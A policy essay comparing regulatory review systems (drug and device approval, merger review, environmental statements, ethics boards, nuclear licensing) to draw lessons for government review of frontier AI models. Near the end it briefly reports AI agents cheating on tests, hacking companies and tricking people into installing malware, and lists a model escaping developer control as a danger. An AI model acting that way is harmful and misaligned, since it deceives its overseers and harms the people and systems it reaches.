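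FDA economists kept disputing the result. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli said the 2012 data contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. After fixing these problems, they found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant". Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, studied 219 drugs in an internal FDA database and again found no association between the timing of approval and later safety problems. They concluded that reviewers probably couldn't have seen most of these problems in the files they had. But only 11 of the drugs were withdrawn, so the study could have missed a fairly large effect.

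Some rushing happens without any official deadline. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) looked at drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, and found that nearly 19% came in December. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, but only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year, but only in Asia. Drugs approved in these surges had more reported side effects, including deaths. Cohen, Gurun and Li suggest that reviewers like to finish pending applications before a break. They couldn't tell whether the public was worse off overall, because they had no data on how much the same drugs helped people.

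Drug approvals clearly bunch together. It is plausible that this makes approved drugs less safe, and most of the estimates point that way, but too few drugs have been withdrawn to be confident that the effect exists, let alone how large it is. If the effect is real, abolishing deadlines would be a poor remedy, since the December rush would remain. Cohen and co-authors propose spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or reviewing some of the drugs approved in busy periods again before they go on sale.

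### What happens when the time runs out

An FDA reviewer who misses a target delays the drug, but in some other systems a reviewer who misses the deadline can no longer stop the product.

| Review | Time limit | If the reviewer hasn't decided | How the reviewer gets more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human trial of a drug | 30 days | The trial may begin | Orders a hold and explains why |
| Large merger | Usually 30 days | The companies may close the deal | Asks for more documents |
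| New drug | 6 or 10 months (target) | The company keeps waiting | Refuses approval, or extends the date after major new data |
| New chemical | 90 days | The company keeps waiting | Extends the period, or asks the company to suspend it |
| Full environmental statement | 2 years | The project keeps waiting | Sets a new date after consulting the applicant |
| Covered AI model | Up to 30 days | The developer may go ahead | The executive order provides no way |

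Merger review shows why letting deals go ahead by default can work well. Companies planning a large merger must notify two federal agencies and wait, usually for 30 days. The agencies ask for more documents in only about 2% of cases, and almost all the other deals go through without a written approval. When the agencies do ask, handing everything over often takes months, and the companies can't close until 30 days after that. To stop the deal, the government then has to persuade a court. A staff shortage mostly means that the agencies investigate fewer mergers.

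The law on toxic substances changed in the opposite direction. Under the original 1976 version, a company could start making a new chemical if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let 90 days pass without acting. Since Congress changed the law in 2016, the EPA has had to make a finding about every new chemical before the company can start. If the agency is late, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait.

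The limit is still 90 days, but GAO reported in 2023 that the EPA rarely met it, and some reviews have taken more than a year. The change of default isn't the only reason for the delay, because the new law also made the reviews more demanding. A backlog now keeps all the waiting chemicals off the market, including any that would replace something more dangerous, whereas the old rule would have let them through unexamined.

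### How reviewers and companies stop the clock

A regulator can most easily avoid a deadline by ruling that an application is incomplete. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether an application is fit to review. If it refuses, as it first did with Moderna's flu vaccine, the main review period never starts. Since 2012, the FDA has measured its target for most new drugs from the end of those 60 days, so a "10-month" review now takes a year from the day the application arrives.

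A reviewer can also ask for more data. At the FDA, a major addition to the file can extend the target date by three months. At the EPA, companies often agree to suspend the 90-day review period because they would rather take time to answer a question than get an unfavourable finding.

In merger cases, a company can withdraw its notice and refile it within two business days at no extra charge. This gives the government a second 30 days for review, which the company accepts in the hope of avoiding a full investigation. Merging companies also sign agreements not to close the deal for some weeks after they are legally free to. Both steps are voluntary, but companies are reluctant to antagonize an agency that is deciding whether to sue.

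These manoeuvres make official review times look shorter than companies' actual wait, but they aren't always abuses. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly restarting a 60-day clock. A reviewer who can't lawfully stop the clock must either refuse a product or let it through on bad evidence. It makes more sense to allow pauses but require a written reason for each, and to publish the total time from first submission to final answer alongside the official figure.

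### The 2023 limits on environmental reviews

In June 2023 Congress gave agencies two years to finish a full environmental impact statement and one year for the shorter environmental assessment, according to CEQ's *NEPA Deadlines and Timelines Reports*. It also limited full statements to 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects, and assessments to 75. The Interior Department had already set itself a limit of one year and 150 pages, but Linklaters, a law firm, says such limits have historically been hard to enforce.

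The new law has somewhat more force. Agencies must account to Congress for missed deadlines, and a project's sponsor can go to court, an option that Inside Energy & Environment (2023) calls entirely new. A judge who agrees that the agency is late sets a new deadline, generally within 90 days.

Agencies can easily get around the limits. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, the two years start when the agency decides that it needs a full statement or that a right-of-way application is complete, so it can gather information for months beforehand. Mondaq reports that the agency can also extend the deadline "in consultation with" the applicant, which is weaker than needing the applicant's consent. A developer who needs that agency's permit has good reason not to sue it over a missed deadline. The page limits exclude appendices, which were already longer on average than the statements.

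Reviews have become faster, but the limits can't explain much of the improvement yet. Half of the full statements that agencies finished in 2024 took at least 2.2 years, so agencies must have begun them before the law existed, in 2022 or earlier. The small number of late full statements reported to Congress is also weak evidence, because a review that began just after the law passed had until June 2025 to finish. The one-year limit for assessments has been tested for longer, and assessments account for nearly all of the missed deadlines that agencies have reported.

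Congress had also given agencies $1 billion in 2022 to help them carry out reviews. If full statements do start arriving within two years, it will be as hard as it was at the FDA to separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of added staff.

A deadline could also produce unfinished studies. Under some agencies' 2025 procedures, staff must publish the study when time runs out, in as complete a form as possible. That would shorten reviews, but a judge can still send back a study that leaves something out, and then the project has to wait for the court as well.

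### The 30-day window for AI models

Executive Order 14409 lets the government examine a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to trusted partners. The time limit is short and the default favours release, so the process as written is closer to merger review than to drug approval. But the order leaves out some of the details that make a deadline work.

According to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), the developer and the government first determine whether the model is covered, and only then does the developer provide access for up to 30 days. The clause, which binarybreakaway (2026) quotes in full in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, sets no time limit for the first step. If officials took three weeks over it, the whole review could last about seven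 weeks. The clause also doesn't define access. If a developer handed over the model one week and its final safeguards the next, the two sides could disagree in good faith about when the 30 days began.

The order has no provision for pausing the review period once it has started. That protects developers from endless requests for more data, but testers who find something alarming on day 29 can't formally ask for another week. They would have to ask informally, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asks whether the government might use the review period to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions. TechTarget (2026) doubts that the process will be voluntary in practice for companies that work with federal agencies or bid for government contracts. The merger agencies get extra time from such companies in much the same way, but they also have a published procedure for demanding it.

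The user-fee law paired its deadlines with money for reviewers, but the order provides none. If several developers submit models in the same month, the testers will have to divide their time among them. The FDA's record suggests that many of their findings would then arrive in the last few days of the window. The testers have no power to approve models, so they can't approve one too hastily, but they could easily deliver a thin report, or a good one too late for the developer to fix anything.

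If the government doesn't respond within the 30 days, the developer may legally go ahead, but that doesn't mean the government is satisfied. The same is true of mergers, where the agencies can still sue after the waiting period. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission began warning some companies by letter that it was still investigating and that they would close their deals at their own risk. Even after sending such a letter, it would have to go to court to undo a merger.

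An AI developer has less protection. The Commerce Department didn't need a court to force Fable 5 offline, even though government testers had helped examine its safeguards. After that, a careful developer will probably wait for officials to say yes, even if the order's deadline has passed.

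## Does sorting cases by risk keep review focused?

Tiering sorts cases by expected risk, so reviewers can spend an hour on a harmless case and months on one that could kill people. A deadline puts the same pressure on both. Ethics boards, the FDA's device reviewers and the agencies that carry out NEPA have used tiers for decades.

### Three systems with three tiers

A study of people may be exempt from the main federal rules if it fits one of a few low-risk categories, such as an anonymous survey. If a study involves minimal risk and its type of research is on a federal list, one experienced board member can approve it through "expedited" review. All other studies go to a meeting of the full board.

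Since 1976 the FDA has sorted types of medical device into three classes. The maker of a Class I device, such as a bandage, generally just registers its factory. Most Class II devices go through a process called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, generally need clinical evidence and formal approval. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of mostly young companies that put the average cost of dealing with the FDA at $24 million by the 510(k) route and $75 million by the Class III route.

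| System | Light tier | Middle tier | Heavy tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics boards (active studies at Indiana University) | Exempt: 27% | Expedited: 46% | Full board: 12% |
| Medical devices (all US devices) | Class I: about 47% | Class II: about 43% | Class III: about 10% |
| NEPA (all federal reviews) | Categorical exclusion: about 95% | Environmental assessment: under 5% | Full statement: under 1% |

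The device shares come from the FDA, and the NEPA shares are estimates that GAO reported in 2014. The ethics figures come from Indiana University's *IU HRPP Quarterly Report* for mid-2024. Most of the university's remaining studies relied on another institution's board.

The mix of review types varies by campus. At the University of Colorado's Colorado Springs campus, 67% of applications were exempt and only 3% went to the full board, according to UCCS's *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Indiana's large medical school probably explains much of the difference.

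Sorting cases by risk saves time. AAHRPP (2022), which accredits research protection programmes, collected 2021 figures from academic institutions. The median wait after a complete submission was 12 days for an exemption, 22 for expedited approval and 43.5 for approval by a full board.

### Exempt studies that offices review anyway

Twelve days is still a long time to wait to hear that a study is exempt. The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences reminds its researchers in *Revised Common Rule to Bring Welcome Changes to Exempt Status Research Categories* that an ethics board may still have some oversight of an exempt study. The word "exempt" suggests otherwise, since it sounds as if nobody has to look at the study.

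Federal officials once considered excluding some low-risk work from the rules altogether. *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review* explains that they gave up the idea after commenters asked who would decide whether a project qualified and how to document the decision. The 2018 revision of the Common Rule widened the exemptions instead. The University of Oregon's *Exempt Review Changes* says the revision merged one category into another and added three, including one for "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree to take part.

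Universities still decide how much checking an exempt study gets. Oregon's researchers assess their own projects but can't start until they receive a formal letter. University of Nevada, Reno's *566. Exempt Review and Approval*, a policy updated in August 2026, gives a university office sole authority to review and approve exempt research. Michigan is less strict and lets researchers determine themselves that some projects are exempt. The typical wait for exempt projects handled by its board's staff was about 8 days in fiscal 2024, compared with 18 for expedited review (University of Michigan (2024)).

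These checks stop researchers from exempting their own work too freely, but they also turn the lightest tier into a small review. The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) notes that research institutions sometimes add unnecessary work by going beyond what federal agencies require. *Exempting low-risk health and medical research from ethics reviews*, which compares four countries, found a similar pattern in ethics review. It describes a British alternative, Proportionate Review, in which three committee members consider a low-risk study remotely and aim to answer within 21 days. This process cut review times for such studies by a third.

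There seems to be no national count of American universities that adopted the wider exemptions. The best before-and-after figures come from hospitals. *Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections* (Tsan, 2025) followed more than 100 Department of Veterans Affairs research sites from 2016 to 2024. Exempt studies rose from about 6% of the total to 21.9%. Among audited studies, the share needing repeated board review after approval fell from 83% to 47%. These institutions, at least, used the lighter tier a great deal once they were allowed to.

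There is only weak evidence for Tsan's further conclusion that the revision appeared to weaken protection. Tsan based it on the share of audited consent forms that were missing or unsigned, which rose from 0.03% in 2016 to 0.12% in 2024. The share had already reached 0.11% in 2018, before the new rule took effect, so nearly all of the rise came too early for the rule to have caused it. Serious unexpected injuries showed no trend. These figures give little reason to think that moving low-risk studies out of full review hurt anyone, though they have no comparison group and the pandemic fell in the middle of the period.

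### Risky products on the light route

Tiers can also let dangerous things through with too little review. Critics have said this for years about the FDA's 510(k) process, because a new device can qualify by resembling an older one that nobody tested in a clinical trial. After a series of small changes, a device can also be very different from the original.

DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal artificial hip, reached the US market this way in 2005. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010 because too many were failing. By then, about 93,000 people worldwide had received one. In a 2013 *New England Journal of Medicine* article, Brent Ardaugh and colleagues traced the ASR XL back through dozens of earlier devices spanning more than five decades. Some of those devices had gone out of use because they failed too often.

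Diana Zuckerman and colleagues found that 71% of the FDA's 113 most serious device recalls from 2005 to 2009 involved devices cleared through 510(k). The FDA was clearing around 3,000 devices a year through 510(k) and approving only a few dozen new Class III devices, so a 510(k) device was much less likely to end in a serious recall than a Class III one. The 71% figure therefore doesn't prove that the lighter route is unsafe, though people often cite it as proof. The lower recall rate doesn't vindicate the route either, because Class III devices are riskier to begin with. Judging the route requires knowing how many of the recalled devices a clinical trial would have caught, which recall counts don't measure.

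In April 2009, the federal agency in charge of offshore drilling approved BP's plan for the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico under a NEPA categorical exclusion. A year later the well blew out, killing eleven workers and spilling oil for nearly three months. A full environmental impact statement might not have helped much, since the agency had already written broader ones about drilling in the Gulf and had treated a very large spill as unlikely. If a reviewer underestimates a case's risk, tiering exempts the case from the closer review that might have exposed the mistake.

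### When devices move to a lighter tier

Even within the tier that gets the heaviest review, the first device of its kind has taken longer to get through. In *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern compared the first device of each new kind with the second, using FDA approvals from 1977 to 2007. The first devices spent 34% longer in review, or an extra 7.2 months. Earlier studies of drugs had found that the first product in a group had the advantage. In a discussion on IGERT 2013 Video Hall, a showcase for graduate research, Stern noted that the longer review also shortens the time the first device has the market to itself.

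Stern found that technical novelty explained little of the extra time the FDA took to approve the first device of a type, but that approvals got faster once the agency had published objective guidelines for that type. Much of the extra time seems to come from the agency working out what evidence to ask for. If so, a published standard can shorten review without moving any cases to a lighter tier.

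Rogers compared device types that the FDA moved to a different class with similar ones that it didn't, before and after the change. Moving from Class III to Class II raised patent filings and submissions to the FDA by 140% to 315%. Entry by new firms rose by 600%, but from a low base of one new firm per device type every ten years. Companies with little experience of the FDA increased their submissions most.

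The safety results for these devices are unclear. Serious injuries and deaths did not change by a statistically significant amount, but that does not rule out harm, and Rogers's preferred estimate suggests a meaningful rise in hospitalisations. Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, called the safety results in an earlier draft mixed and somewhat noisy.

Moving from Class II to Class I, where makers need almost no permission, had a more surprising result. Hospitalisations linked to the devices fell by 61% to 71% compared with what Rogers would otherwise have expected, and the price of procedures using them fell by 32%. Rogers thinks the main reason is liability. A company whose device had been through 510(k) could often use that fact as a defence in court, and it lost the defence when the requirement went away. Two of his tests fit this explanation:

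- Safety improved most at large companies, which have more to lose in a lawsuit than a small firm that can declare bankruptcy.
- A later group of devices had no such legal protection before the FDA moved them in 2015, and their safety didn't change.

Some proposals, including one Ball once made, would protect AI developers from lawsuits if they obtain a certificate. If the review behind the certificate is light, that protection may leave the public less safe than no review at all.

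Rogers's findings apply to old, familiar products, because the FDA chose which devices to move to a lower class and generally picked those whose risks it thought it understood. He estimates that moving a type of device from Class III to Class II makes it less safe unless the type has been on the market for about 30 years. For a move from Class II to Class I, the threshold is 63 years. These figures are rough because they come from fitting a straight line to scattered data, but it makes sense that moving older types is safer, since engineers need time to learn how a product fails.

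In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2015) compared American and European medical device rules to study how much testing is worthwhile. They found that doctors and patients learned useful things about quality from the stricter US requirements, and that US testing was close to the best level while Europe's was too light. Rogers reached a different conclusion mostly because he studied mature devices.

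### Letting the applicant check its own work

Regulators short of staff sometimes keep the heavy tier but let the applicant carry out much of the review. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some employees of aircraft manufacturers to approve parts of a design on its behalf. In 2019, the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all of this work itself. A manufacturer's engineers also know its aircraft better than anyone in the government does.

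The Boeing 737 MAX showed how a regulator can miss a growing risk after delegating review. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could automatically push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move part of the tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The FAA had delegated approval of the safety assessment to Boeing, and important FAA officials did not know how powerful the system had become. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

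A congressional investigation later published a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did this work for the FAA, in which 39% of respondents said they had encountered undue pressure. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

The MAX's review was also narrower because the FAA certified the plane as a new version of the 737, which it had first approved in 1967, and concentrated on what had changed. This approach avoids a lot of repeated work, but it relies on the company to describe the changes fully. In 2020, Congress restricted the FAA's power to delegate decisions about critical design features that it has not yet examined itself. The agency still delegates many other decisions, which is probably unavoidable with the staff it has.

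### Which AI models should count?

Most AI laws so far have two tiers, covered and not covered, and they draw the line differently. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on California's law, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework. New York uses the same two figures, and Illinois has passed a similar law. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure.

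| Test | Where it applies | Can developers tell in advance? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | California and New York (10^26), EU (10^25) | Usually | Capable models trained cheaply |
| Revenue | California and New York ($500 million, for the fullest duties) | Yes | Capable models from small firms |
| Measured capability | Executive Order 14409's classified cyber threshold | Only roughly, before testing | Dangers the test doesn't measure |
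| Whether the weights are open | Reported exemption in the White House framework | Yes | Any open model, however capable |

Computing power and revenue are popular criteria because a developer can calculate them in advance and a regulator can check them from records, but neither measures danger. A capability test measures it, at least for the harms the test covers, though somebody has to run the test properly on a finished or nearly finished model. Under the executive order, a developer that never asks whether its model qualifies in effect puts it in the light tier.

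Unlike the others, the open-model exemption depends on how a developer releases a model. Open models' weaker abilities may have justified not spending time on them in August, but under the terms Dahlkamp and colleagues reported, an open model that later caught up would still be exempt. The EU also excuses open models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk, which seems the better rule.

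### A cheaper model that slips under the line

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and it proves very good at breaking into computer systems. California's law covers this model. Suppose also that better training methods cut the computing needed to match it by two-thirds every year. That is close to a 2024 estimate by researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere that the computing needed for a given level of language ability halved about every eight months.

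| Years after the original model | Operations needed to match it | Above 10^26 (California)? | Above 10^25 (EU)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 6.7 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 7.4 × 10^24 | No | No |

After one year, a second company can sell an equally capable model in California without the law applying to it. This is true whatever the company's revenue, because the extra duties for large developers apply only to those with a model above the computing threshold. A test based on a developer's total AI spending would still cover a large company but not a small one. A capability test would cover both, as long as they submitted to it.

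A later model that matches the original is less dangerous if defenders have spent the year fixing the flaws the original could find. But the original may have been acceptable only because its developer put strong safeguards around it, and nothing would require the later model's developer to do the same.

A developer can also take a shortcut by distillation, training a new model on a stronger model's outputs. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Amendments later agreed with the governor brought the law's definitions close to California's.

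Over time, a fixed computing threshold becomes too broad as well as too narrow. If the price of computing falls by 30% a year, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $24 million in four years. By then, firms far behind the frontier could be crossing the threshold with models that raise little concern. Lowering the threshold would catch more cheap but dangerous models, but it would also catch more of these low-concern ones.

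### Who moves the line?

California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model" and "large developer." Only the legislature can change them. This protects developers from a regulator that keeps expanding its own authority, but a year or more could easily pass between a recommendation and a new law.

The EU's system is more flexible on paper. The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold to keep up with the technology, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It can also designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as test results and the number of users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose systemic risk, and one whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months. However, this flexibility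 leaves developers less sure how their models will be classified, and much depends on the Commission's judgement.

The history of medical device regulation suggests that regulators are slow to move products into lower-risk classes even when the law allows it. The FDA moved certain soft contact lenses down a class in 1994, but the change took nearly a decade, largely because the agency was relying on manufacturers' private data. Rogers calculates that more than 80% of Class III device types have been around for over 30 years, the age at which his estimates support lighter review. Officials have little to gain from reclassifying these devices, and they would be blamed if one then hurt someone.

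Moving a product to a higher risk class can be just as slow. The FDA first cleared surgical mesh for repairing pelvic organ prolapse through 510(k) in 2002 and warned doctors about complications in 2008. It didn't move the mesh into Class III until 2016, and in 2019 it ordered the remaining products off the market because their makers had not shown that the mesh was safe and effective enough. The National Academies recommend checking regularly whether new information should change a risk tier, but an agency with a backlog will usually put off those checks unless the law sets a deadline.

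Capability thresholds need this kind of upkeep too. If the government doesn't change its cyber threshold as models improve, more developers will cross it every year, and testers will again be examining nearly everything. If it raises the threshold to keep the work manageable, models as capable as those it reviewed in 2026 will go out without review. That may be fine once defenders have caught up. But because the threshold is classified, outsiders won't know whether officials raised it for that reason or because they were short of staff.

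## Can law hold a reviewer to its purpose?

Under US rules on human research, an ethics board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained" from a study (quoted in *Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research on human exposure*). A board reviewing a study of police bias may ask whether it could get the officers who take part into trouble, but not whether the findings could lead a city to cut its police budget.

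### How far ethics boards obey

The most direct test of this rule, published in 1985 by the psychologists Stephen Ceci, Douglas Peters and Jonathan Plotkin, examined how 157 university boards responded to invented proposals for studies of hiring. Some of the studies would look for discrimination against minorities or white men, and others for something less sensitive, such as bias based on height and weight. When the methods raised no ethical problem, boards were about twice as likely to reject the politically sensitive studies. The main reason they gave was the possible political effect of the findings, which the rule required them to ignore.

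Ethics boards may keep to their limits better now. Around 2020, researchers at Stanford University set up a separate panel to review projects seeking money from the university's AI institute for possible harm to society, which its ethics board was not supposed to consider. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. Stanford would have had less need for the panel if the ethics board had felt free to ignore that restriction.

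Boards also go beyond their job by asking for changes to a study's design, as the Lidz study found. The same boards rarely discussed how researchers would monitor their data or protect vulnerable people, even though the rules ask boards to consider both, according to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*.

Researchers have little recourse when this happens. The AAUP, an association of American professors, points out that the regulations don't provide for an appeal. A university may create an appeals process, but it doesn't have to. The limit therefore depends largely on the board's restraint.

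Some people want to remove the limit. *The Need for IRB Leadership to Address the New Ethical Challenges*, about research with portable brain scanners, argues that boards should assess the technology's effect on society. *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers* questions whether boards are equipped for such judgements, since nobody can fully assess a project's impact before it has results. That seems right for most studies, but it is less convincing for experiments that might make a virus more contagious, where the knowledge itself is the danger. However, the US government has covered those experiments with separate policies.

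### *Seven County* and the scope of environmental review

Under NEPA, courts often pushed reviewers to study more. The Supreme Court tried to reverse that pressure in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025).

The case concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and wrote a study of more than 3,600 pages. The Board noted the effects of extra oil drilling in the basin and extra refining on the Gulf Coast but did not fully analyse them. An appeals court threw out the study and the railway's approval, largely for that reason.

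All eight justices who heard the case disagreed with the appeals court. The five in the majority held that an agency doesn't have to study the effects of separate projects, even foreseeable ones, especially if it has no power over them. They also told courts to defer to an agency's choices about what to study, as long as they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". A court should now cancel a project because of a flawed study only if it has reason to think a better study might have changed the agency's decision.

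Justice Sotomayor and two colleagues reached the same result on narrower grounds. According to a summary from IAIA (2026), an association for impact assessment, they would require an agency to consider an effect only if the information could change what the agency does. The board could not lawfully refuse a railway because of what would happen to the oil, so studying the oil could not have changed its decision. This rule would be sensible for an AI reviewer too, because an office that can act only on hacking risks has no use for a study of unemployment.

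Agencies have won most of their cases since the ruling, as they did before it. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) examined 44 decisions that applied the ruling and found that agencies won more than 80% of them. They also won about 80% of appeals in the decade to 2022. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, suggests a larger change: agencies won outright in 11 of the 19 appeals decided in 2025 before the ruling, and in 11 of the 12 decided after it. These samples are small, however, and the cases differed between the two periods.

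The remedy a court orders when an agency loses may matter more for delay. WilmerHale reports that judges have tended to send a flawed study back to be fixed while leaving the project's approval in place. But a court in Washington state threw out a Forest Service study because its maps and plans were too vague for the public to comment on. Opponents will probably also turn to other laws, such as the Endangered Species Act.

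Nobody yet knows how much the ruling will speed up construction. Goldberg's *Seven County's Legacy Still Unwritten A Year Later* (2026) reported that the ruling's effect on new projects was untested because businesses had been cautious. Lawyers also disagree about how new the standard is. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the justices clarified the old standard or replaced it.

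The ruling only partly remedies mission creep, because it lets an agency study less without requiring it to. The railway board had forecast how many extra oil wells might follow, which NEPA didn't demand, and the majority said only that the board should not necessarily earn "bonus points" for this. An agency can still study separate projects, though the 2023 page limits would push most of the detail into appendices.

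A footnote in the opinion describes a firmer protection. If an agency refuses a project, the applicant can argue that the law that gives the agency its power did not allow it to consider environmental harm at all. An AI developer could use the same argument against a reviewer who considered dangers outside the list, but only if Congress had written the list into the law that created the review.

### Telling the nuclear regulator to count benefits

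Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, to consider the benefits of approval, but did not change the list of harms it reviews. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 required the commission to rewrite its mission statement to say that licensing should be efficient and should not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy or its benefits to society. In January 2025, the commission adopted a new statement that refers to "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology.

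This directly addresses the blame problem, since under it staff should also count a good reactor that never gets built as a loss. But it is weak by itself, because the legal test for a licence is still adequate protection of public health and safety. A company probably couldn't overturn a refusal by quoting the mission statement.

In May 2025, President Trump added stronger measures in Executive Order 14300. He told the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to cap the hourly fees it charges applicants, so that a slow review would cost the agency money. He also told it to reconsider the assumption that even tiny doses of radiation add to the risk of cancer, and to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026.

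Licensing has become faster. The commission's staff finished the safety review of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in December 2025, after about 18 months instead of the planned 27, and the commission approved construction the following March. But the reforms don't explain all of the speedup. The commission approved a second design from another company, NuScale, six days after Trump signed the order, so nearly all of that review took place before the order. Kairos Power's second test reactor got its permit in November 2024, about 16 months after the company applied, compared with more than two years for its first. The second review began before the ADVANCE Act, and the company could reuse much of its earlier application.

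The objections are mostly about safety and independence. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that the Act was meant to weaken oversight, not to make licensing more efficient. Until the mid-1970s one agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it largely because the two jobs conflicted. Critics see the new mission as a step back towards that arrangement.

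In June 2025 Trump fired one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson. The next month, Politico's E&E News reported that a member of the administration's cost-cutting team had told the commission's leaders to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors that the Energy or Defense Department had already tested. In January 2026 NPR reported that the Energy Department had rewritten its own safety rules for a group of experimental reactors, cutting hundreds of pages, and had shown the new rules to the companies but not the public.

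None of this shows that any reactor is unsafe. It will take years to find out, because a mistake in the review of TerraPower's plant couldn't hurt anyone until the plant is built and running. So far, a mission to count benefits has sped up review most when political pressure came with it, and the same pressure could make a reviewer ignore real risks.

### Which dangers the AI rules name

AI rules differ a great deal in the harms they cover:

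| Rules | Dangers covered | How serious? | Must officials agree before launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model escaping control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | No |
| EU code of practice | The same kinds of weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; other systemic risks the developer identifies | No fixed number | No |
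| Executive Order 14409 | Advanced cyber capabilities | Classified threshold | Officially no |
| China's generative AI rules | 31 listed risks, including political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of privacy | No minimum | In practice, yes, for most public services |

The list of routes to harm in California's law probably does more to keep the law narrow than the death toll it sets. Anyone applying the death toll before a release has to forecast, and with enough imagination a reviewer could trace 50 deaths to a model that gives poor medical advice. The damage threshold isn't very high. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, and one insurer put the losses of large American companies at $5.4 billion. An ordinary software bug like that would pass California's damage threshold, but it wouldn't match any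 of the listed routes.

Every developer who signs the safety chapter of the EU code must examine four listed dangers. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. This open-ended requirement makes the code harder to evade and harder to predict. Executive Order 14409 has the narrowest scope, though outsiders can't check whether testers keep to it.

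China's system shows how broad a list of risks for review can be. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", which includes anything that might undermine state power. Companies must keep at least 2,000 test questions and try their models on a sample. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 services.

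That purpose was broad from the start, so China's system isn't an example of mission creep. But it shows what Londoño and others fear from an American reviewer with power over products that generate speech. A company also can't easily predict what an official will consider harmful to state power.

Unlike American rules, the Chinese standard tests models for excessive caution as well as excessive permissiveness. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, but it may refuse no more than 5% of those it should answer. No American proposal sets a similar limit on excessive caution by the reviewer.

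### Adding a new danger openly

A fixed list of dangers will eventually miss something serious. In September the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI pointed to recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests, hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) calls this behaviour a "warning shot". *Trust but Verify* adds the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research and improve very quickly. The executive order's list covers these dangers only where they involve hacking.

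De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, would extend review from single models to groups of agents that share tools and data. Two agents that each pass a test might still do damage together. But hundreds of companies assemble such systems from models they didn't build, so this change would bring many more businesses, as well as more kinds of harm, under review.

Anyone who wants to add a danger to the reviewer's list can say that the world has changed, so it helps to ask whether the new danger is about as serious as those already listed, whether testers can measure it, and whether holding back a release would reduce it. A model's ability to escape its developer's control is about as serious, testers can at least partly measure it, and holding back a release would probably reduce the danger. Mass unemployment may be just as serious, but a 30-day review would hardly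 affect it.

Under American drug law, the government can temporarily ban a new street drug that poses an imminent hazard, after giving 30 days' notice. The ban lasts two years, and can be extended by one, while officials assemble the evidence for a permanent ban. An AI reviewer could add a new danger to its review in a similar way, by publishing what the danger is, the evidence for it and the kind of test it will use. The addition would lapse unless legislators approved it.

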